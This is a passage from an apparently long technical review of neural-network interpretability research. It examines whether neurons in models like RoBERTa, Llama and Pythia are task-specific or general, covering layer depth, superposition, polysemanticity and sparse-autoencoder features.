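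Hanna and colleagues also tested whether reasoning tasks overlap with grammar because they are written in sentences. They added pure arithmetic, such as "25 + 3 =", and a task that requires repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the language-form circuits by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.11 for ordinary reasoning tasks, so grammar is unlikely to explain most of that overlap. However, circuits too depend on paired inputs, and values outside the circuit still contain whatever the two inputs share. A reasoning circuit can seem to work without grammar because the rest of the model still supplies the grammatical information.

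### Language units and sentiment

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a much broader contrast to select units. They compared 240 ordinary sentences with 240 strings of invented words, such as "LUT REE UMLY", and chose the dimensions of each layer's output whose absolute values were most reliably higher for the sentences. Because only the sentences have grammar, real words and a meaning, this contrast can pick up units that respond to grammar but can't separate them from units that respond to the words or the meaning.

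Setting 1% of these dimensions to zero in ten models badly damaged their performance on language tests, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions did little harm. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the altered Mistral 7B kept repeating "fool". Using similar contrasts for other abilities, AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for social inference in four. Han and colleagues found separate domains in all six of their models, but they used larger models and a different method.

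Hanna and colleagues object that the selection may have picked up outlier dimensions, whose values can be 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Slight inaccuracies in these values can ruin a model, so zeroing them would ruin it even if they had nothing to do with language. The objection is reasonable but not decisive. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked dimensions by a t-statistic, which doesn't change when all of a dimension's values are multiplied by 20, so large values alone wouldn't get a dimension selected. But an outlier could still be selected if it responded reliably to sentences, and the gibberish from Mistral looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of grammar.

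One of the language tests was SST-2, the set of film reviews that Wang and colleagues used with RoBERTa. Zeroing the language units harmed performance on SST-2 and CoLA, which tests grammatical acceptability, much more than on QNLI, the question-and-answer task. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that QNLI may rely more on other units. The models may also have had less accuracy to lose on it. Judging sentiment in these models depends on some units that distinguish sentences from strings of invented words. We can't tell from the experiment whether those units encode grammar or the meanings of words like "superb", and losing word meanings would be enough to explain the worse performance on film reviews.

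## How the answer changes from lower to upper layers

Most of the results so far are averages or counts over a whole model, which could hide a division between general features in the lower layers and task-specific skills in the upper ones. If that division exists, grammatical information should be easiest to find in the lower layers, and neuron rankings for different types of task should differ more in the upper layers.

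### RoBERTa's rankings in each layer

Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlations between their seven tasks separately for each of RoBERTa's 12 layers. They report that the rankings become more task-specific from layer 1, next to the input, to layer 12, next to the output. Their appendix also puts specific skills in the higher layers. Its next sentence places neurons with general skills and neurons with specific skills both "in the lower layers", but the second "lower" is almost certainly a mistake for "higher".

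Ackermann and Ohmer found that the best neurons for a task tend to be in the upper layers. The conclusion that skill neurons are task-specific therefore applies mainly to RoBERTa's upper layers and may not hold for layer 2.

Wang and colleagues cite an older probing study in support, *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* by Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019). They summarise it as showing that pre-trained models learn general skills in lower layers and specific skills in higher ones. Liu and colleagues trained probes on each layer of several early language models, including BERT. They found that higher layers were more task-specific in recurrent networks, but saw no such steady trend in transformers. RoBERTa is a transformer, so the study supports the claim less than Wang and colleagues suggest.

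### Why a correlation can fall with height

Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in correlation as a sign that tasks share features in the lower layers. For instance, several tasks might use the same neurons for negation, while the upper layers use that information to produce different answers.

Shared vocabulary could produce the same pattern. Lower layers respond more to particular words, as Geva and colleagues found in their 16-layer model. Suppose that "not" is more common in unfavourable reviews and in MNLI's contradictions. A lower-layer neuron that responds only to "not" would rank high for both sentiment and inference. The agreement between the two rankings would depend on one word, and might disappear with different texts.

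The correlation also depends on how many neurons in a layer can predict a label at all. Only attention carries information about the text to the soft prompt's positions, so many lower-layer neurons may hardly react to it there, and these neurons would tend to rank at the bottom for every task. Suppose that a share p of a layer's neurons react to the text, that the same neurons do so on two tasks, and that the rankings are otherwise unrelated. The rank correlation is then about

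ρ = 3p(1 − p)

The formula follows from scaling the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The average ranks of the two groups of neurons then differ by one half, which gives a covariance of p(1 − p)/4. Dividing this covariance by the variance of the ranks, 1/12, gives the formula.

If half of the neurons in a lower layer react to the text, the correlation is 0.75. If 90% react in an upper layer, it is 0.27. This drop looks like growing task-specificity, but in both layers the order of the reacting neurons in one task is unrelated to their order in another. Ackermann and Ohmer suspected that inactive neurons had a similar effect on their comparison of T5 with RoBERTa.

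Several comparisons could separate these explanations:

- **Shuffled labels.** Keep the tuned prompts but shuffle each task's labels before scoring the neurons. Neurons can then predict the labels only by luck, so any correlation that remains in a layer must have another cause, such as which neurons react to the text.
- **Crossed texts and questions.** Rank neurons for two questions about the same film reviews, such as whether the review is favourable and whether the film is a comedy. Then rank them for sentiment in restaurant reviews. If a layer's rankings agree only when the texts are the same, the texts explain the agreement better than a shared skill does.
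- **Part-of-speech neurons in each layer.** Carry out the part-of-speech test proposed earlier one layer at a time, using activations at the words' own positions. If general grammatical features matter mainly in the lower layers, disturbing the part-of-speech neurons in layer 2 should harm all seven tasks, while doing so in layer 11 should do little harm.

The part-of-speech comparison is the most direct because it tests whether the tasks depend on a known feature. Reporting the gap in correlation between same-type and different-type pairs in each layer would also help, since neurons that never react raise both correlations.

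### Grammatical information before and after fine-tuning

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) measured grammatical information in each layer directly. They trained probes to predict part-of-speech, phrase type and semantic class from the layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, before and after fine-tuning each model on six tasks. Unlike prompt tuning, fine-tuning changes the model's own weights.

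In fine-tuned BERT, the probes mostly did as well as before fine-tuning up to layer 9. Above that layer, the drop in accuracy depended on the task. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the decline began as early as layer 5 and was much steeper, at more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning confines linguistic information to the lower layers and reserves the higher ones for the task.

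They also ranked the dimensions of all layers together by their importance to the part-of-speech probe, then retrained the probe on only the least important 5%. The table shows its accuracy after fine-tuning on three of the six tasks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After film reviews, SST-2 (%) | After question answering, QNLI (%) | After paraphrase, MRPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
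| RoBERTa | 95.3 | 60.4 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| XLNet | 91.2 | 35.2 | 10.3 | 78.8 |

The most important 5% of neurons still gave at least 94.7% accuracy in every case, so fine-tuned RoBERTa and XLNet keep information about part-of-speech, but in fewer places.

The figures from before fine-tuning matter more for the skill neurons, because Wang and colleagues left RoBERTa's weights unchanged. Before fine-tuning, even the dimensions that contribute least to the probe predict part-of-speech very well, and the information extends into the upper layers. The neuron rankings probably diverge there because the upper layers contain both grammatical information and information about the answer, and predictivity measures only the latter, rather than because grammatical information has run out. A soft prompt could still change what the upper layers contain, and testing this would require running the same probes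 on a prompt-tuned model.

Linguistic information persisted in the higher layers after fine-tuning on MRPC, sentence similarity (STS-B) and an inference task (RTE), but faded after fine-tuning on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks rely more on linguistic knowledge. However, each of those tasks has fewer than 6,000 training examples, while SST-2, the smallest of the others, has about 67,000. Since the researchers used identical settings for all the tasks, the larger data sets may simply have changed the models more.

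### Removing the lower or upper half

Durrani and colleagues also removed either the top six or the bottom six of each model's 12 layers and measured the remaining model's accuracy on three tasks.

| Model | Task | All layers (%) | Without top six (%) | Without bottom six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 88.1 |
| | MNLI | 84.0 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| | QNLI | 91.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
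| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 83.7 |
| | MNLI | 86.4 | 84.4 | 61.6 |
| | QNLI | 91.7 | 90.0 | 63.7 |
| XLNet | SST-2 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 87.5 |
| | MNLI | 86.0 | 83.5 | 68.1 |
| | QNLI | 90.4 | 88.0 | 83.0 |

Removing the bottom half of the layers did more harm than removing the top half in every case, especially in RoBERTa. The proposed explanation is that RoBERTa keeps its linguistic knowledge mostly in the lower layers and so loses nearly all of it, while BERT still has some in the higher layers.

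XLNet doesn't fit this explanation well. After fine-tuning, it loses even more linguistic information from its upper layers than RoBERTa does, so removing its bottom half should be at least as harmful. But XLNet loses 7 points on QNLI, the same as BERT, while RoBERTa loses 28. Removing the bottom six layers also means that layer 7 receives raw word vectors instead of the processed ones it was trained to use. Models may differ in how well they adapt to this, regardless of how much grammatical information their lower layers encode.

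RoBERTa classifies the sentiment of film reviews almost as well without its top six layers, even though its best sentiment neurons tend to be in the upper layers. Fine-tuning can apparently train lower layers to replace them. Where a skill is located therefore depends partly on how engineers adapt the model, and the pattern in a model with frozen weights may not hold after fine-tuning.

### Grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

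Much larger models also keep grammatical information in their upper layers. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase.

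To measure how similarly a layer represents the two halves of the pairs, they calculated

similarity = 1 − (A + B)/N²

where N is the number of pairs. To get A, take each original sentence and find its nearest neighbour among the other originals. Then look at the partners of those two sentences, and rank how close the neighbour's partner is to the first sentence's partner. A is the sum of these ranks, and B is the same sum calculated in the other direction. With 2,000 pairs, unrelated representations give an average rank of about 1,000 and a similarity of 0. A similarity of 0.7 means an average rank of about 300.

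When the researchers represented each sentence by the vectors of its last six tokens, sentences with matching grammar had a similarity above 0.7 in every layer. When they averaged each sentence's token vectors, which removes information about word order, the similarity was lower but still above 0.4 in every layer. The similarity of paraphrases, by contrast, was low in the early layers, rose in the central ones and fell clearly only in the last. Acevedo and colleagues found the same broad patterns in two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

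Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech also have the same number of words, so length may contribute to their similarity. To check that the signal was grammatical, the researchers averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence and removed that component from each sentence. This reduced the similarity considerably. Removing the component for a different, randomly chosen sequence usually had a smaller effect, but the effect was also strong in the middle layers for the six-token version. The researchers couldn't explain this, so the evidence for grammar is clearest in the early and late layers.

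These results suggest that general features aren't confined to the lower layers. The sequence of parts of speech in a sentence is a very general feature, and it remains detectable up to the top layer. Information about meaning increases towards the middle layers, but it is also useful for many tasks, so the increase isn't a shift to task-specific skills. However, the measurements are of whole sentence vectors, so they don't show which neurons encode this information or whether the model uses it in any task.

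### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

In each of Llama 3's 32 layers, Saki Norouzi and colleagues found between 84 and 231 neurons that affect the class of the next word. They conclude that neurons associated with grammar are spread over the whole model. Their method partly guarantees this, because they picked candidates in each layer separately and would have found some in every layer even if grammar depended on only five.

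The share of candidates that passed the statistical test for a class preference is more informative. The table adds up their counts for groups of neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Candidate neurons | Passed the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1,687 | 77 |
| 9–12 | 736 | 54 |
| 13–20 | 1,607 | 84 |
| 21–25 | 1,190 | 93 |
| 26–30 | 1,051 | 85 |
| 31–32 | 352 | 51 |

Neurons that prefer particular classes are most common about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way up and least common in the last two layers, so neurons do not become steadily more specialised towards the output.

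By contrast, the classifier that Saki Norouzi and colleagues trained on these neurons was more accurate in the upper layers, averaging 92% in the last five layers compared with 73% in the first five. They conclude that the link between neurons and grammar becomes more distinct with depth. However, the classifier predicts the class of the *next* word, which the upper layers are helping to choose. We would therefore expect its accuracy to rise towards the output even if the model uses much lower layers to recognise the class of the words it has already read.

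### Language and reasoning neurons by depth

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the study of 46 tasks, seems to give the clearest evidence for a division by layer. Han and colleagues expressed each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth to average over six models with 40 to 88 layers. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but only language neurons appeared in the early ones. The researchers suggest that the early layers parse the sentence and later layers reason about the result.

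Within the middle and late layers, the domains used largely different neurons, so we couldn't tell from a neuron's layer whether it handles agreement or arithmetic. Language neurons also remain in the upper layers, so reasoning does not replace grammar there.

The absence of reasoning neurons from the early layers may be partly due to the method. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of each prompt. In several language tasks, that token is part of the word that differs between the two inputs, as in "The actresses" and "The actress", or "Grace noticed that" and "Grace noticed those". In these tasks, even the lowest layers receive different inputs at the last position, so their neurons can easily have different activations.

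Reasoning prompts mostly end the same way. Both "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" end with an equals sign, so neuron activations at that position can differ between the two prompts only after attention has carried over information about the numbers. An early neuron that processes "132" at its own position would get no score, however important it was. Scoring neurons at every position would show whether the early layers lack reasoning neurons. A simpler check would use only language tasks where the differing word comes well before the end, as in "Katherine can't help" and "Thomas can't help".

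It is also unclear whether the early language neurons are general. If they parse sentences for the reasoning domains, disturbing them should harm reasoning. Disturbing all the language neurons together hardly harmed it, but that test didn't separate early neurons from late ones. Setting only the early language neurons to zero and testing all four domains would be more informative.

### Different distributions in different models

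Onami and colleagues found no single pattern across their seven models. In the two Gemma models, the most influential units were mildly concentrated in the middle feed-forward layers. In Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, they were mostly in the attention blocks' queries and keys, from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way up. In the two Qwen3 models, they were spread over all layers.

Earlier studies of factual and cultural knowledge found the important components mainly in the lower to middle feed-forward layers. Onami and colleagues suggest that this depends on the format and content of the input, because those studies used short texts and their own tasks involve long, complex ones. They didn't test this by varying the input, and their results give some reason to doubt it, since the type of model seems to matter more than the type of input. All seven models received the same seven tasks, so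 the input can't explain why Gemma differs from Llama. Within each model, the distribution across layers was also broadly the same for all seven tasks, which ranged from everyday physical problems to law exams and translation.

This study also roughly tests whether general units are in lower layers than specific ones. When the researchers removed the units shared by all seven tasks, the remaining units had a similar distribution over the layers. This is weak evidence for most of the models, because the shared units were only a small part of each task's set. But in Llama they made up 37%, so removing them should have visibly shifted the distribution upwards if they had all been in the lower layers. Llama's shared units are therefore probably not confined to its lower layers, although many of them may be attention units rather than neurons.

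## Whether one neuron has one function

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Classifying a neuron as task-specific or general assumes that it has a single role, which polysemantic neurons don't have. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in the smallest Pythia model that activates on "factors" in "prime factors" and on the fragment "Coven" after "International".

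### More features than neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, and at 90% it stored all five. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network can overlap them with little confusion.

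The simplest case that shows the effect on rankings has three features and two neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement is three directions at equal angles, pointing from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. The features below are invented.

| Word | Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | praise | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| "of" | preposition | −0.87 | −0.5 |
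| "1994" | number | 0 | 1 |

(Unlike ReLU neurons, Llama's neurons can output negative numbers.)

A later layer detects praise by computing 0.87 × neuron 1 − 0.5 × neuron 2. This gives about 1 for "superb" and −0.5 for "of" and "1994", which ReLU turns into zero. The same method recovers the other two features, so two neurons are enough for three features as long as only one feature is present at a time.

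If a word were both praise and a preposition, the activations would add up to 0 and −1, and each feature would appear at half strength. If all three features were present, both activations would be 0 and the later layer would detect nothing. No word is two of these things at once, so the overlap causes no errors here. Elhage and colleagues found that features which rarely occur together tend to share dimensions, though they caution that it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

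### One neuron at the top of two rankings

Neuron 1 separates praise from neutral words, for which both neurons output 0. It also separates prepositions from neutral words, but with the opposite sign. A neuron can score high on predictivity even if its guesses are consistently reversed, so neuron 1 could rank at the top for both sentiment and part-of-speech.

Ablation would also make neuron 1 look general. With neuron 1 set to zero, "superb" and "of" both produce 0 and −0.5, so the later layers receive the same input for both words and performance drops on both tasks. Yet the sentiment task doesn't use the preposition feature. An adjective neuron that helped with both tasks would produce the same results, so a neuron's importance to two tasks doesn't show that the tasks share a feature.

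### Single neurons and combinations in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect over 100 features, limiting each probe to k neurons from one layer, with k between 1 and 256. If a feature has a neuron of its own, a probe with k = 1 should detect it.

In the early layers, features mostly depended on combinations of neurons. The researchers tested 21 compound expressions, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from their parts. For each one, they found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from pairs containing only one of its words. But on a much wider sample of text, these neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because all three activated on that phrase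 but otherwise activated on different ones.

The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to a single property of a whole passage, such as being in French or in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised its loss on French text by 8% and hardly changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, the increase was 0.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues infer from the sizes of the neurons' weights and biases that the first quarter of the layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. This is a problem for the idea that lower layers hold general features, because polysemantic neurons could be part of the reason RoBERTa's neuron rankings for different tasks agree more in its lower layers.

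The number of neurons needed to detect part of speech hardly changed with model size, and single neurons matched grammatical categories only roughly. In the largest model, one neuron activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another activated on most verbs but not passive ones. Each of these neurons may still have one function, because the words that activate it are related.

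It is very hard to prove that a neuron has only one function. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and its maximum is 1.) When the researchers counted every activation, less than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The original test missed this because it compared paper titles with randomly chosen words, which rarely came from section titles. RoBERTa's best neuron for film reviews could also have undetected functions, because Wang and colleagues tested it only on film reviews.

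### Units shared by factual relations

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 2 recalls 12 kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother. They scored each unit in the feed-forward layers by how well its average output distinguished questions about one relation from questions about the others, and selected the top 3,000. They counted the two weighted sums in each neuron as separate units, along with each dimension of a layer's output, which gives 835,584 units in the 7-billion-parameter model.

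Two random sets of 3,000 units would share about 11. The sets for mother and father shared 2,053, but those questions were largely about the same people. The sets for occupation and sporting position shared 297, even though their questions had almost no people in common.

For most relations, setting the relation's units to zero lowered accuracy on new facts of the same kind, while zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. Accuracy usually fell in other languages too, so the units don't just respond to the English wording of the questions. Some of the units also affected other relations. For example, zeroing the units for a star's constellation lowered accuracy on questions about which continent a landmark is in.

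Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that these two relations share an abstract notion of location. If so, the units that serve both have one general function and are not polysemantic. To explore this, they also selected units for 11 concepts, such as "company". The units for the company's chief executive relation overlapped noticeably with those for "company", as one would expect if relations share units because they involve the same concepts. But most units belonged only to a relation or only to a concept.

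Zeroing one relation's units sometimes improved accuracy on another. In the smaller model, accuracy at naming people's mothers rose when the researchers zeroed the units of any of five other relations, most of them not closely related to motherhood. Superposition could explain this, because removing one feature also removes its interference with others. However, each test used only 50 facts, so two more correct answers would raise accuracy by four percentage points, and small gains could easily be chance.

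### Language neurons and the tasks they disrupt

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in languages where they do badly. Their main method of finding language neurons starts with how often each neuron's activation is positive in each of 16 languages. It rescales these frequencies to shares P that add up to 1, then computes

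entropy = −Σ P log P

The entropy is 0 if the neuron's activation is positive in only one language, and highest if it is positive equally often in all 16. Neurons with low entropy count as language-specific.

The researchers trained the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, replacing the activations of the tested language's neurons with fixed values. This changed Llama's accuracy on inference in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu by less than three points. The effect on question answering in Chinese was much larger. In the table, "exact" is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 (out of 100) gives credit for partial matches.

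| Replacement value | Llama, exact | Llama, F1 | Mistral, exact | Mistral, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 77.5 | 47 | 74.9 |
| Average in Chinese text | 10 | 62.8 | 24 | 74.0 |
| 90th percentile in Chinese text | 3 | 56.1 | 0 | 61.6 |
| Zero | 33 | 63.2 | 14 | 53.3 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that the neurons also contribute to the task. They attribute this to polysemanticity, which they did not test directly. The result of replacing activations with their average suggests that the neurons do more than detect Chinese. A neuron that only detected Chinese would already be near its average on any Chinese text, so the replacement should change little.

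But a neuron could vary within Chinese text because it tracks Chinese vocabulary or grammar, which would be one function rather than two. Much of the damage also seems to be to the exact form of the answers. With average activations, Mistral's exact matches fell by half while its F1 score fell by less than a point, which would happen if it gave much the same answers with a few characters added or missing. A second selection method chose largely different neurons and gave a different result, with Llama's exact matches rising from 56% to 61% under average activations.

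### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

If features are directions that span multiple neurons, researchers could look for those directions instead of studying individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Each entry corresponds to a direction, which researchers hope is a single feature.

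*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons. Another language model wrote an explanation of each one from examples, then used the explanation to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the SAE features. The researchers also read through a separate sample of neurons themselves and found that most activated in several unrelated contexts. These results show that a typical neuron in that model is hard to interpret, but they may not apply to neurons selected for a task, which aren't typical.

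Polysemanticity also seems to depend on how a model is trained. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) examined a small model of Python code trained with most of its weights forced to zero. It found neurons that marked each of 16 categories, often with effects ten times larger than those of SAE features.

### Part-of-speech in an autoencoder

Switching to SAE features doesn't produce a single noun or verb unit either. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied an SAE with 131,072 features to layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, using about 250,000 words of English. For each of 17 grammatical classes, they ranked the features with a probe, then took the fewest top-ranked features needed so that 95% of the words in the class activated at least one of them.

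This gave 498 features in total, 12% of which belonged to more than one class. A new probe using only these features identified the class of 89% of words in held-out text, about as well as a probe using all the SAE features.

The groups were far from exclusive. For each class, the researchers divided how often its words activated their own group by the sum of how often they activated each of the 17 groups. The result would be 1 if the words activated only their own group and 0.06 if they activated all groups equally. The average was 0.27, which means that a word typically activates its own group and two or three others. Some of this overlap arises because some English words belong to more than one class, such as "drink", which can be a noun or a verb.

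The features may also work largely by recognising words. The vectors that enter the model's first layer contain no information about context, yet a probe on them reached 88% accuracy, the same as the probe on all the SAE features. When the researchers gave each word a random class, the probe still got 54% right. Bondielli and colleagues add that their evidence is predictive and doesn't show that Llama uses these features.

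### Agreement with about 200 neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons of neurons with SAEs often treated the dimensions of the feed-forward layer's output as neurons, although each dimension mixes the contributions of many neurons.

Researchers tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B using pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent". They used 300 pairs to find the neurons involved and another 40 to test them. They ranked neurons by attribution score, left the highest-scoring ones unchanged and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

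The researchers needed about 100 times as many output dimensions as neurons to reach the same result. SAE features still did slightly better than neurons until the researchers changed the attribution method. The new method treats each non-linear step as a fixed multiplication when it calculates gradients, and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With this method, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and setting those neurons to their average values removed nearly all of it. The researchers then needed about as many neurons as SAE features. This count includes a neuron once for each token position where it is used, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.

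In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 changed the most likely answer from the capital to the state in most cases. An automatic description had already linked this neuron to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

These results show that neurons can be a practical unit for finding and changing a behaviour, but not that each neuron has one function. Each test sentence for agreement follows one of four simple templates, so the tests would reveal little about any other functions of the 200 neurons. The capital neuron might likewise do something unrelated in a poem or a computer program.

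### What the objection changes

The claim that RoBERTa's sentiment neurons matter more to sentiment tasks than to topic tasks still holds even if every neuron in the set has ten other functions, because it concerns the effect of disturbing the whole set. Polysemanticity would tend to hide this difference, since disturbing the neurons would also damage any unrelated features they carry. The same applies to the separation between grammar and reasoning in larger models, although that finding is still subject to the limits of paired inputs.

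Claims that a set of neurons is general need more care. If hundreds of neurons matter to law, medicine and translation, disabling them will hurt performance on all three, so an engineer should leave them intact. But this doesn't establish that the three tasks share a feature, such as part-of-speech, because one neuron can hold several unrelated features. If features were packed into neurons at random, the tasks' neurons would overlap only by chance, and the observed overlaps are often far larger. However, the toy networks suggest that packing isn't random, so unrelated features could also overlap more than chance predicts.

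The evidence usually doesn't justify calling an individual neuron a "sentiment neuron." A high score on film reviews supports only the narrower claim that the neuron predicts sentiment in film reviews with a particular prompt. An engineer who edits the neuron can't assume that the edit will affect only that task. A high rank for both sentiment and part-of-speech doesn't make a neuron general either, as neuron 1 in the example shows.

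Testing that last case requires varying one property at a time. Suppose a neuron ranks high for both sentiment and adjectives. One could compare its activations on "superb" and "dreadful", which are both adjectives, and then on neutral adjectives and neutral nouns. If its activations differ only in the first comparison, it probably tracks sentiment and ranks high for adjectives because they often express opinions. If they differ only in the second, it probably tracks part-of-speech. If they differ in both, it carries both kinds of information, and a single label would be misleading.
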